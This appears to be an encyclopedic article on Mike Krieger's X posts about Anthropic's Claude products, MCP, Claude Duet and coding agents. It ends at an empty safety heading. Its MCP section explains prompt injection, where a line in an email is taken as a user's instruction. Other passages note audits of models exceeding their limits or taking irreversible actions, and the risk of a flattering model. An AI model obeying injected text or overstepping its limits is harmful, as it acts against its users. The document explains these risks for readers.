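# Mike Krieger's X account (@mikeyk): Claude products, AI deployment and safety

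## The account, its author and the surviving record of his posts

Mike Krieger is a Brazilian software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2010. Since May 2024 he has worked at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI system Claude. He posts on X as @mikeyk, mostly about Claude and the products Anthropic builds on it. He ran all of those products for his first twenty months at the company, and since January 2026 he has helped lead Anthropic Labs, a team that builds experimental products.

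Krieger moved to California in 2004 to study at Stanford University, where he met Kevin Systrom, his future Instagram co-founder. He wrote most of the app's early software himself and stayed as chief technology officer until 2018, six years after Facebook bought the company. Instagram passed a billion monthly users in his last year there. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer* (2024) reports that he built an engineering team of more than 450 people. In January 2023 he and Systrom launched Artifact, an app that used machine learning to recommend news articles. They had a staff of seven. A year later they decided the market was too small and closed the app, and Yahoo bought it in April 2024. Krieger joined Anthropic the next month.

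Readers need a few terms to follow his posts. Claude is a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write text and computer code. The assistant app that people use to talk to these models is also called Claude. Several of the products Krieger posts about are agents. An agent takes on a whole task, such as finding out why a program crashes and fixing it, rather than just answering a question as an ordinary chatbot does. It works through many steps with little supervision, opening files, running commands, checking the result and trying again.

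Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. Cowork brought the same abilities to office work, and Anthropic merged it with Claude's chat in September 2026. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, begun at Anthropic, for connecting AI models to data and software, such as a company's calendar or customer database. Anthropic often releases products like these first as a "research preview", an early version labelled unfinished and offered to a limited group of users. Mythos-class models belong to the tier above Opus, another of Anthropic's model lines. Anthropic initially restricted that tier in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

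### The move from product chief to Labs

As chief product officer, Krieger oversaw product engineering, product management and product design. In a press release reported by PYMNTS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company chose Krieger because he knew how to make products that people find easy to use, and Anthropic wanted new ways for people to work with Claude, especially in the workplace. The product and engineering staff numbered about 30 when he arrived, and by autumn 2025 the product organisation had several hundred people.

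Anthropic changed Krieger's job on 13 January 2026, announcing in *Introducing Labs* that it was expanding Labs and that he would build there alongside Ben Mann, one of the company's founders. Ami Vora, who had joined at the end of 2025, took over the product organisation and would work with Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer. Field (2026) reported in *Anthropic shakes up C-suite to expand its internal incubator*, for The Verge, that Krieger's new title was "member of technical staff". He would report to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and lead Labs jointly with Mann.

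Labs had started in mid-2024 with two people, and eWeek's *Anthropic Makes Leadership Changes for Labs Expansion* (2026) reported a plan to double the team within six months. Anthropic described the work as a sequence in which a few people experiment with what the newest Claude model can only just do, early users try rough versions, and the company turns the popular ones into reliable products. After January, Labs handled the experimental stages and Vora's organisation handled the scaling.

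Claude Code is the company's main example of the sequence working. It went from a research preview to what Anthropic calls a billion-dollar product in six months. MCP had reached 100 million downloads a month by the time of the announcement. Cowork had come out as a research preview only the day before, and Labs built it in a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Labs team gets a shake-up as Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger joins*. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list any failed Labs projects, though an incubator normally has many.

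Krieger gave his own reasons in May 2026, in an interview with Alex Heath for the newsletter Sources, *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*. As the product organisation grew, he had drifted out of what his coach calls his "zone of competence". In the autumn of 2025 he told Daniela Amodei that he wanted to leave and start a company, but he stayed because he could run a new version of Labs instead. As he described it, the team resembles a group of start-ups. Most of its members are former founders, it works in two-week sprints, and its internal mission is to "find the next Claude Code".

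He also gave Labs two jobs: to close the gap between what Claude can do in principle and what people get out of it day to day, and to act as "advanced scouts" who find out where the models need to improve next. Krieger's own project concerned agents that work on one task for a long time, and its lessons went into Anthropic's Managed Agents product. The team's work also led to Claude Design, which lets non-designers have an agent mock up a screen or page.

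Until the move in January 2026, a post from @mikeyk about any Claude product came from the executive responsible for it. Now the authority of his posts depends on the product. He may well have helped build the Labs products he writes about. On new models and the main Claude app, he is a well-informed colleague of the people responsible, so his remarks about the app's future are no longer commitments by the person who sets its plans. Outsiders do not always recognize this distinction. News reports in April 2026 still gave his title as Anthropic's chief product officer, and in June the Big Technology Podcast introduced him as "the head of Anthropic Labs", which leaves out Mann.

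Krieger is still an Anthropic employee writing about Anthropic's products, so he has every reason to dwell on what works. This does not make his posts false. They are good evidence of what Anthropic released and wanted people to notice, but much weaker evidence of how well the products work for paying customers.

Anthropic's interests have also conflicted with Krieger's role at Figma, the design software company. He joined its board in July 2025 and left in April 2026, at about the time Anthropic launched Claude Design. The launch reportedly sent Figma's share price down sharply, apparently because investors thought the two companies' products overlapped. Krieger maintains that the products serve different uses, with Figma's suited to more polished production work and to collaboration.

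### What Digg counted

The best available figures on the account come from Digg, a link-sharing site that its founder, Kevin Rose, has turned into an aggregator of AI news. It follows 1,000 people in AI research, investing and media. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* explains that Digg drew up the list from X's social graph, which maps who is connected to whom.

Digg's June 2026 profile of @mikeyk lists 467,200 followers. Digg also uses software to sort 120 of his recent posts by topic. The last column below converts each topic's share into a number of posts.

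| Digg's label | Share of posts | Equivalent out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude features | 26% | 31.2 |
| Claude Code | 18% | 21.6 |
| "Artifact features" | 16.8% | 20.2 |
| Partnerships | 14.3% | 17.2 |
| Model releases | 12.5% | 15.0 |
| Venture investments | 10.4% | 12.5 |
| Hiring | 2.1% | 2.5 |

Posts about what Anthropic sells or is about to sell (Claude features, Claude Code and model releases) make up 56.5% of the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the third label, "Artifact features", seems to refer to Claude's artifacts, which are documents, web pages or small programs that the model produces in a panel next to the conversation. The label could also refer to the news app Artifact, but Krieger and Systrom closed that app in January 2024, and he would have had little reason to describe its features more than two years later. If the whole label belongs to Claude, the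 product posts come to 73.3%. The software may have mixed the two meanings, in which case the figure lies somewhere in between.

The label "venture investments" is less clear. It could mean Krieger's own stakes in young companies or the funding rounds of firms he follows. If it means his own stakes, about a tenth of the sample involves a financial interest besides his job.

None of the seven labels names safety, which is noticeable because Krieger is a senior employee of a company that eWeek, among others, describes as the safety-focused alternative to OpenAI. Safety was probably not one of the account's main subjects in this sample, but he may still have posted about it. A post that announces a model and mentions the tests it went through would most likely be labeled as a model release. The smallest label Digg used covers two or three posts, so a similar number about safety could easily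 have been counted in the larger groups. Twenty such posts would have been harder to miss, if the software had a safety category at all. Krieger did talk about safety elsewhere that month, insisting on the Big Technology Podcast that Anthropic's warnings about its models were material and not marketing.

The decimals in these shares are also unreliable. If the software had put each post under one label and counted, every share would correspond to a whole number of posts. Most do not. For example, 10.4% of 120 posts is about 12.5. The software may divide a post among several topics or weight some posts more than others. Either way, a difference of two or three percentage points between labels means little.

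The dates of the posts are also uncertain. Digg's profile came about five months after Krieger moved to Labs, so the 120 posts all come from his time there only if he posted more than about 24 times a month. Otherwise, some date from when he ran every product, and the shares cover both jobs.

### Which posts survive outside X

Digg's percentages include ordinary posts, but the posts whose full wording survives elsewhere are a much narrower selection because of how aggregators and reporters choose them. According to ChatAI's *Digg Returns With a New Mission*, Digg takes in data from X in real time and ranks stories by views, likes, comments and saves. This favors posts that belong to widely shared stories over posts that few people react to.

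Suppose Krieger announces a new Claude model in the morning, and in the afternoon answers a user whose agent has deleted the wrong folder. Thousands of people share the announcement, Digg attaches it to the day's main story, and reporters quote it. Perhaps forty people see the reply and nobody copies it, though it would be more useful to a reader who wants to know where the product falls short.

Two articles preserve different parts of what Krieger wrote when he joined Anthropic in May 2024. Gruber (2024), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted several sentences in which Krieger praised Anthropic's research, saw great potential in combining it with careful product development, and wrote that Claude could help people "innovate at a faster pace and at a lower cost". Gruber did not name the platform, but McKay, in *Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger Joins Anthropic as Chief Product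 Officer*, identified the source as a post on X. McKay's summary includes the same point about research and product, and adds that Krieger admired the talent, empathy and pragmatism of his new colleagues. Both writers were probably using the same post or thread. Neither included the replies or any answers Krieger gave.

Coverage of his move to Labs is even thinner. eWeek quoted an X post, but it came from Anthropic's company account and invited people to apply for jobs. Krieger gave his fullest explanation four months later, in the interview with Heath.

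The surviving texts therefore lean towards launches even more than the account does. By Digg's count, about a quarter of his recent posts dealt with partnerships, investments and hiring, but hardly any of those have been copied in full. Replies are the least preserved. If customers asked questions or complained, or if Krieger corrected an announcement an hour later, those replies are on X, under posts the aggregators had already covered.

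## What the posts say about Claude launches, coding tools and open standards

In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's biggest rival, OpenAI, announced on X that his company would support MCP, the connection standard Anthropic had released the previous November. Krieger, who was then Anthropic's chief product officer, posted that he was "excited to see the MCP love spread to OpenAI". His reason, which TechRepublic quoted, was that language models are most useful when they connect to "the data you already have and software you already use".

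### How MCP works

A language model on its own can draw only on its training and the text it is given, so it can't read a user's calendar or change an appointment. Before MCP, a developer who wanted a model to do either had to write custom code for each pairing of an AI application and a calendar.

MCP divides the work between two programs. A server stands in front of a data source or a piece of software and offers its functions in a standard form. A client inside the AI application calls the server. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move Thursday's meeting with an accountant:

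1. The client connects to the calendar's server and asks what tools it has. The server returns a list, perhaps "find events" and "change event", with a description of each tool and the inputs it needs.
2. The application passes this list to the model, together with the user's request.
3. The model cannot run anything itself. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the inputs, in this case "find events" with Thursday's date and the word "accountant".
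4. The client sends the request to the server, in many applications only after the user has agreed. The server searches the calendar and returns the meeting.
5. The application adds that result to the text the model is working from. The model can then ask for "change event", or tell the user that it found two accountants.

The calendar's owner writes one server, and any application with an MCP client can use it. With this shared standard, developers can connect each of 5 AI applications to each of 40 data sources by writing 5 clients and 40 servers, instead of 200 custom links. In practice, the work shrinks by less than the drop from 200 to 45, because developers still have to handle sign-in and permissions for each server.

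MCP gets information to the model, but the model may still misread it, ignore it or fetch the wrong file. TechRepublic therefore overstated what the standard does when it told readers that developers can use MCP to make sure chatbots answer only from relevant information. MCP also brings a new risk, because whatever a server returns becomes part of the text the model reads. If an email contains the sentence "forward this thread to the following address", the model may mistake it for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

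### Why a rival's support mattered

OpenAI first added MCP to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers who build agents, and promised to support it later in its API and the ChatGPT desktop app. Microsoft had brought MCP to Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents, about a week earlier, and the coding companies Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph had also announced support. The Decoder's *OpenAI adopts competitor Anthropic's standard for AI data access* describes MCP as already widely adopted, with many integrations.

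OpenAI's decision still gave developers more reason to write a server. A company that sold accounting software could now expect one server to reach Claude, Microsoft's agents and, before long, ChatGPT. Each new server made the standard more attractive to other AI companies, whose adoption in turn made servers more worth writing. Just after OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft released a server for Playwright, its browser automation software, so that agents could click, type and navigate the web through MCP.

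Anthropic gained from this because a server written for ChatGPT's users would work with Claude too. But once both assistants can reach the same calendar and customer database, those connections are no longer a reason to choose Claude, and the two companies have to compete on their models and app design. Krieger's welcome therefore involved a bet that Anthropic would do better in a larger market with shared connections than in a smaller one of its own.

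His argument about usefulness is plausible for office work. Someone who asks for a summary of last month's sales needs a model with access to the sales data, and a more capable model without that access will not help. The argument is weaker when the user can supply everything in the request, as in proving a theorem or explaining a paragraph. It also doesn't account for the harm that a mistake or a successful prompt injection can do, which grows as the model gains access to more accounts and grows further when it starts to act without a request.

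### Claude Duet and the claim about judgment

Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an agent, on 21 October 2026. Krieger posted the same day that Duet had helped him with questions for a fireside chat, monitored Slack over a weekend and ordered a book when he asked. He credited the underlying model, Opus 5.5, which he called the first with the judgment to be proactive in the right ways.

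These examples carry different risks. Krieger can cross out a suggested interview question if it is dull. Ordering the wrong book wastes a little money, but Duet ordered it only after he asked, so the only purchase among the examples didn't show initiative. The weekend on Slack is the best test of his claim because Duet had to decide for itself which messages deserved his attention.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes the same division of labour in more general terms. Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected apps, then follows those apps through the day and sends a message only when something needs attention. The user can also give it tasks, from scheduling a meeting to building a sales forecast or a web app. Anthropic had merged the main Claude app with Cowork five weeks earlier, and *Claude Cowork and chat are now one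 Claude* presented the main app as a place to hand over a task. Duet differs in that it can begin with something the user has not noticed.

Anthropic says that Duet checks with the user before acting on the user's behalf, but also that it built Duet to decide what needs the user, what can wait and when to check first. This leaves part of the decision to the model, so checking does not seem to be a fixed rule for every action. Anthropic also says that a program called the auto mode classifier approves Duet's actions. Such a classifier sorts proposed steps into allowed and not allowed. Anthropic uses the same one in Claude and Claude Code to stop steps that the user did not ask for.

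So it matters to the user whether "approved" means approved by a person or by a classifier. A person who sees a draft email can notice that the tone is wrong for this client, or that the deal fell through yesterday. A classifier can check thousands of steps without fatigue, but it can use only the information it is given. Krieger's book order began with a person's request, but his post gives much less detail about the steps in between, when Duet works alone and only the classifier checks its actions.

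Several other safeguards limit what a mistake can cost:

- Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens, so an attacker who tricks the model can't simply get it to recite them.
- A second classifier, new with Duet, checks each message for leaks of sensitive information. Anthropic designed it, along with a set of standing instructions to the model, to refuse requests for the most sensitive kind.
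- The defences against prompt injection come from Anthropic's earlier research on agents that use web browsers.
- Anthropic's own testers and an outside firm tried to break into the system, and the company pays outsiders who report flaws.

Most of these deal with Duet doing too much. An agent that does too little can serve a user just as badly, and that failure is harder to see. Suppose 400 Slack messages arrive over a weekend and six of them matter. Duet reports four of the six, plus one that doesn't matter, and on Monday the user may well be pleased. The user will learn about the two missed messages only when somebody complains or by reading the other 395, which is the work Duet was supposed to save.

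The same problem applies to Krieger's weekend unless he went back and read the channels himself. His anecdotes show that Duet can do these three things, at least once, for an experienced user whose accounts are already connected. They can't show how often it misses an important message, or how it copes with the inbox of a small business owner, one of the groups Anthropic built it for. Krieger also has years of practice judging what a Claude model will handle well, which most customers lack.

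Few readers could have tried Duet that day. Anthropic offered the preview by waitlist, starting with American subscribers to its paid Pro and Max plans, and the waitlist was still in place ten days later, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you*. Duet costs subscribers nothing extra, but it counts toward the same usage limits as the rest of Claude. An Anthropic executive is unlikely to run into those limits, but a subscriber who already does would have to weigh a morning brief against an afternoon of ordinary work.

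### What Anthropic had measured in Opus 5.5

Krieger's three anecdotes don't include the comparison with earlier models that the word "first" in his claim requires. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (22 September 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. It also resisted prompt injection better than Opus 5.

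This supports half of what Krieger wrote. An agent with access to someone's email should avoid irreversible steps. But a model that did nothing would also avoid them, and it would be useless as a proactive assistant. To test the other half, Anthropic would need to measure whether the model speaks up at the right moment. For example, it could give several models the same month of messages and compare their alerts with a list the account owner made by hand.

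Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the tier above, on most work, which complicates the claim further. If good judgment came from general capability alone, Fable 5.1 should already have had it. Krieger may have meant that the restraint was new, which would fit the audit. Cost may also have played a part. Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads, and price matters more for an agent that follows a person's apps all day than for a chatbot that runs only when asked a question. A cheaper model could therefore make a proactive product practical even if its judgment were no better.

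The announcement's evidence on coding varies widely in strength. One early tester finished a migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that Anthropic says would have taken an engineering team weeks. That is impressive but, like Krieger's own stories, it is a single case. In another test, Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading time of every page in a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. The second result is more informative for programmers because it includes the failure and compares both models on the same task, though it covers only one task, which Anthropic chose.

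That September, Anthropic also released a beta of redesigned Projects in Claude Code, a regular subject of Krieger's account. In the Claude app, a project had been a place to keep related chats, reference files and standing instructions together. Anthropic's *Projects redesigned* describes the change as a move "from folder to conversation".

### A map of the Iron Tangle

In September 2026, Krieger used Claude to make an artifact unrelated to work, an interactive map of the setting of Matt Dinniman's *The Dungeon Anarchist's Cookbook*. In the novel, the third in a popular fantasy series, the characters have to find their way through the Iron Tangle, a subway system made from all the world's underground railways tied into a knot.

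The system is a good subject for a clickable map. The book's description calls it impossibly complicated, and a map would help readers who have lost track of which line goes where. It would be absurd for most people to hire a programmer to make one, but a fan can get one as an artifact by describing it. A list of features doesn't bring this kind of small, personal software to mind.

The map is also easier to judge than the Duet anecdotes, because anyone who knows the book can check the stations and connections against the text, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Krieger's Slack. The stakes are lower too, since a misplaced station does no harm. A successful map is therefore weak evidence of how reliably Claude would draw a real network for a transport company.

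### How Krieger usually makes his case

Unlike his earlier posts, Krieger's posts about the map and Duet both start from something he did with the product himself. When he joined Anthropic in May 2024, he wrote about what Claude could do for people, and in March 2025 he argued for MCP in general terms. The change fits his move from running all the products to building some of them, though two posts from each period are too few to be sure of a pattern.

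He is more consistent in emphasizing one ability per product. For MCP he chose connection to existing data and software, and for Duet he chose judgment. This makes the posts easy to remember and gives readers a specific claim to check, unlike a general promise of a better assistant. It also makes one ability seem to explain the whole product, when Duet's usefulness depends just as much on its permissions, its price and the apps a person has connected.

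It is harder to say that Krieger regularly credits colleagues. He praised his new co-workers when he joined Anthropic. He is also generous in the MCP post, but towards a competitor whose decision had just made Anthropic's standard more valuable.

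## What he says at length about coding agents, company adoption and product design

On X, Krieger mostly gives conclusions. He explains his reasoning in podcasts and conference talks, where he often says that once Claude writes the code, the delays in making software shift from typing code to other parts of the process.

### How much of the code Claude writes

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes to a shared body of code that colleagues normally review before merging. Krieger used pull requests as his unit in *Mike Krieger*, a June 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. He made a broader claim at a Cisco conference in February 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*. Anthropic published its own measurement in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*.

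| Date | Claude's share | What the figure counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over half, "probably over 70%" | Pull requests at Anthropic | Krieger's estimate |
| June 2025 | 95% or more | The code of Claude Code itself | Krieger's guess |
| February 2026 | "Effectively 100%" | Code for most Anthropic products | Krieger's statement |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged into production code | Anthropic's measurement |

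The share of pull requests Claude writes is a poor measure of its share of the code, because pull requests vary so much in size. If Claude submits seven fixes of 20 lines each and engineers submit three new components of 500 lines each, Claude has produced 70% of the pull requests and less than 9% of the lines. Claude's share of the lines can also be higher than its share of the pull requests.

The podcast also helped spread a figure that Krieger did not give. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, told him that an Anthropic engineering lead had put the share of code written by AI at 90%, and Krieger did not dispute it. The figure became the first takeaway on the episode's page in Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next*. That autumn, Amodei reportedly gave the same figure for Anthropic, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it probably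 wasn't true.

The "effectively 100%" and 80% figures count different things, so the drop doesn't mean that Anthropic's engineers went back to typing code. Anthropic explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the measured 80% covers only production code that it can trace to Claude. The tracing misses some of Claude's code, and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than 20%. Krieger's claim also covered only "most products". The measured figure is still the better one to quote, because Anthropic has said what it counts.

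### Where the delays went

In June 2025, Krieger named two new bottlenecks. One was the merge queue, where finished code changes wait to enter the deployment system. Anthropic had to redesign its queue because so many more pull requests were arriving. The other was deciding and agreeing on what to build before any coding began.

Krieger told Rachitsky that the Claude Code team had stopped checking every line of code. Instead, a second Claude reviewed the code and a person checked that the result worked. He could imagine this leading to a codebase nobody could maintain or understand, though that hadn't happened.

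By February 2026 he sounded more confident. He said Anthropic had built "scaffolds" around Claude that let the company trust the code it wrote, and that Claude was a "super tough grader" of his own pull requests. In July he was more cautious, saying in a conference talk that "we are definitely still bottlenecked on review," according to the transcript in Conffab's *How Anthropic Builds* (2026). He added that more review time would not be enough, because people were struggling to understand what the changes did. A colleague who received 2,000 lines might recognize them as code but understand nothing more.

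Krieger's teams now often send a page, made with Claude Code, that explains a change's purpose and trade-offs. He doesn't read every line. He gives Claude the questions he would have asked and has it investigate. This saves time, but if Claude has misunderstood the task, its explanation may contain the same misunderstanding. In Every's *AI Makes Building Products Easy*, an interview from earlier in 2026, Krieger described telling Claude that he would not trust its reading of its own code and wanted a real test. He also asks engineers why they chose a particular design, and they often answer that the model chose it.

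The share of bugs an automated reviewer catches depends on which bugs are counted. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic's team of reviewing Claudes catches "pretty much every bug", Fortune (2026) reported in June. In a retrospective test, however, Anthropic found that an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had slipped past skilled engineers and reached customers, so they were probably harder to catch than average.

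Anthropic's staff are delegating larger pieces of work to Claude. Krieger said in July that most of them now hand over tasks by tagging Claude in a shared Slack channel. One colleague had made Claude responsible for part of the codebase and told it to watch a feedback channel and fix problems as they came up. According to the conference organiser's notes (AI Engineer, 2026), he did not explain how permissions work in this arrangement or when Claude has to refer a decision to a person.

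### Fear of missing out, and what to measure

Krieger thinks many companies bought AI for a bad reason, their chief information officers' fear of missing out. In a podcast interview in October 2025, he said that two years earlier companies often had no definition of success and "were driven by this AI FOMO". *Instagram cofounder rips 'AI FOMO' that caused a rush to adopt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his advice to ask whether a product is good now and whether it is set up to succeed and scale.

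His point about defining success is sound. Suppose an insurer buys an AI assistant for its claims handlers. If it has recorded that claims take nine days to settle and set a target of seven, it can check after six months whether it has met the target. Without a goal more specific than "use AI", it will have little evidence beyond the handlers' opinions of the tool.

For Claude Code, Krieger recommended a simpler measure, the number of engineers who use it each day. He said daily use figures "don't lie" because people don't return to a tool every day unless it provides value. This measure will show when a company has paid for software that nobody opens, but it is a poor test of productivity. Engineers may open a tool every day because their manager tracks usage, or because they mistakenly believe it helps. In July 2025, the research group METR found that programmers took 19% longer on their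 tasks when they used AI tools. Those tools were far weaker than today's agents, so the 19% shouldn't be applied to current products. But Anthropic itself cites METR's work as evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

Krieger had been warier of usage figures four months earlier, when he was discussing Claude rather than advising customers. He told Lenny's Podcast that social media-era engagement metrics would be the wrong approach, because optimising for Claude's likability might produce a model that flattered users or prolonged conversations. He preferred to ask whether Claude had helped people get their work done, and mentioned a prototype that took about 25 minutes instead of an estimated six hours.

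The two positions are partly compatible. A company that designs for daily use has a reason to make its product habit-forming, unlike a customer who only counts users. Even so, the earlier standard is a better answer to Krieger's October question, "did it help?"

Anthropic's own attempts to answer that question show how hard it is. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was four times their normal output, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Most customers have less data than this. When they hear an Anthropic executive say that Claude writes "effectively 100%" of the code, some may well feel the same fear of missing out that Krieger criticised.

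Krieger has also found that customers can't always keep up with Anthropic's releases. After a redesign of the Claude app, an angry customer wrote that they had just recorded 20 hours of training material for their company and would have to do it again. Krieger told Every that Anthropic now takes more care over how it introduces changes to business customers and gives them some control. For example, they could switch Cowork off from the day it launched. But he still expects them to accept that the core product will keep changing.

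### Overbuilding

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, Krieger said that Instagram's small team had to choose between projects such as video and improvements to its core platform. With coding agents, he said, a start-up could pursue more such projects at once, according to Willison (2025), in *Live blog*.

By 2026 he was describing the problems a team can have when it doesn't have to choose which features to build. He told Every that the team on one of his Labs projects had "way overbuilt" the first version before any early users saw it. Each extra option took about one pull request, so the team kept adding them. The product ended up with a "matrix of functionality" that was hard to test and hard to explain to newcomers.

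A product with *n* features that users can each turn on or off has 2ⁿ possible configurations. Five features give 32 and twelve give 4,096. Nobody needs to test them all, but even the number of pairs that might interfere with each other grows from 10 to 66. The twelfth feature can conflict with any of the other eleven, even if an agent writes it in an hour.

Agents can also do some of the testing. When Krieger had Claude test a work-journal app, Claude complained about a difficult boss to the app's built-in chatbot, which was also Claude. No programmer would have written that test. But more testing doesn't help new users, who still meet all twelve features at once. Krieger compared this to starting a television series at the final episode.

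He traces the problem to Burbn, the app he and Systrom worked on for almost a year before they stripped it down into Instagram. Their biggest mistake, he said, was to keep adding features in the hope that the next one would make it work. Claude recently rebuilt Burbn for him in about two hours and added photo filters, which the original never had. Krieger thinks models are good at adding features but not very good at working out what to cut, which people learn by watching a product in use.

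His remedy is to release earlier and to be willing to start again. Labs released Cowork early, in a version that left out a great deal but was useful enough to show what people wanted. Programmers have usually avoided rewriting a product because it could take a year and lose details that the old version got right. Krieger says a rewrite at Labs now takes days, and the model can check whether anything is missing. He once had Claude convert a Labs project of at least a couple of hundred thousand lines from one programming language to another over a weekend.

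Removing a feature that people already use is harder. At Instagram, perhaps 20 features were each used by only 4% to 5% of users. If those groups didn't overlap, cutting all 20 would take something away from 80% to 100% of users.

Styles, a Claude setting for how the model writes, was a similar case. When Krieger spoke to Every, Anthropic had held off removing it because a few companies depended on it, including one whose chief executive had written a house style for all employees. By July, Krieger thought Anthropic had recently removed it, and he argued that skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for Claude, worked better. He didn't say what had happened to the companies that relied on Styles.

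### Two-week reviews and "agent plus canvas"

Labs limits overbuilding partly by stopping projects early. Krieger said in his July talk that the team reviews each project every two weeks, in a process it calls "persevere or pivot", and has shut down projects in basically every cycle. Anthropic's public account of Labs had mentioned only successes.

He requires someone on each project to have conviction about the problem. He told Every that some projects failed because nobody on the team believed in them. He also keeps teams small because, on larger teams, people who can each get a lot done with Claude soon spend their time working out who should do what. The person who leads a project usually doesn't manage the others on it, so Labs can close it without reorganising the department.

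A two-week limit suits ideas that early users can try quickly, but an agent meant to handle a company's annual accounts might need months before anyone could judge it. A fortnightly review could favour products that make a good demonstration.

One idea that survived is what Krieger calls "agent plus canvas". In his May 2026 interview with Sources, he applied the phrase to productivity software and gave Claude Design as the first example. The canvas shows the work, such as a page layout, next to the conversation with the agent. The user and the agent can both work on it directly, so a user who wants to move a heading doesn't have to describe the change and wait for a new version, as in an ordinary chat.

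Anthropic has since used a similar design in more products. In September 2026 it released test versions of Claude Docs and Claude Slides. In Docs, colleagues can edit a document together while Claude drafts sections and adds comments, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*.

### The "broken abstraction"

Anthropic had also let its product line become hard to explain. By spring 2026, Claude users had to choose between chat, Cowork and Claude Code, a split Krieger described to Sources in May as "a broken abstraction we need to fix". He said Anthropic was "shipping our harness strategy" instead of a product. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, so his complaint was that Anthropic was showing customers its engineering decisions.

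In July he added that the average person could not explain why the three were separate, and that they didn't work well together. Someone could plan a whole project in Cowork and then have to ask for a block of text to paste into Claude Code. He also said he had been spending some time on this outside Labs, so he still had at least some involvement in the main app.

Anthropic took the first step on 8 July, when it began merging Cowork into the chat interface for subscribers to Max, its more expensive personal plan. Cowork tasks could also keep running after users closed their laptops, an improvement Krieger had outlined in May. That day he wrote on X, "Keep an eye out for even better Chat + Cowork integration soon, too" (quoted in Heath, 2026, *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app*).

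The fuller merger followed ten weeks later, on 16 September. Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, described it as taking Claude from three modes to two, because Claude Code stayed separate. Pro and Max subscribers got the change first. Team plans still had the old Cowork in early October, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Cowork Merger* (2026).

Users no longer have to decide at the start whether a request is a question or a task. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Two Claudes for One!*, counted that distinction among the more confusing ones in Anthropic's range. But Anthropic has fixed only part of the problem Krieger described, because in his own example someone still has to carry a plan from Cowork to Claude Code.

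The merger could also make simple requests more expensive if Claude treats them as jobs for an agent. Nolan cites a Stanford study in which agentic coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, as simple chat tasks. Krieger didn't address this when he criticized the three products, although a separate chat mode had at least let users choose the cheaper option.

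### Claude Design and Figma

Krieger's departure from Figma's board raised the question of whether Anthropic would compete with the companies that buy its models. Figma had worked closely with Anthropic to build Claude into its design software. Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that he resigned on 14 April, effective immediately, and had no disagreement with the company. According to the news article *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board* (2026), Figma disclosed the resignation the same day The Information reported that Anthropic's next model would come with rival design tools. Heath later wrote that Krieger had left after Claude Design launched, but these dates indicate that he resigned before the launch, when the tools had only been reported.

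Many people took the launch as a sign that Anthropic planned to compete in every kind of business software. Krieger argued that the two products serve different uses. He also said in the May interview that Anthropic makes its own products when they "say something new", and that it "would be a tragedy" if Anthropic's product were the only one in any field.

His distinction between quick mock-ups and polished work fitted the first version of Claude Design, but Anthropic has expanded the product since. By July, Anthropic had hired a team for it and put out a big second release. Krieger said in his talk that people were already building whole games with the tool, and that the line between a design and a working app was getting blurrier and he wanted to blur it further. In September, Anthropic made Claude Design available inside every conversation. A company that once needed Figma for its early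 mock-ups now has less reason to use it for them.

His plans for health are similar. In the May interview, he described Anthropic's partnership with the testing company Function Health as the start of what could become a much larger health effort of Anthropic's own, which could reasonably worry a partner. A year earlier, he had advised start-ups that specialist knowledge and close customer relationships would protect them for at least one to three years, and had given legal software as an example. He had also said he wanted to supply models to biotech companies rather than build a complete laboratory system.

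Figma has not collapsed. News coverage of the resignation described it as a $10 billion company, and the investor site that hosts Figma's filing valued it at $14.3 billion some time after its annual meeting in June. Share prices move for many reasons, so this only weakly supports Krieger's view that there is room for both products. The number of Figma seats that customers pay for after their staff get Claude Design would be better evidence.

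## How he presents Anthropic's safety stance, and how it compares with the record

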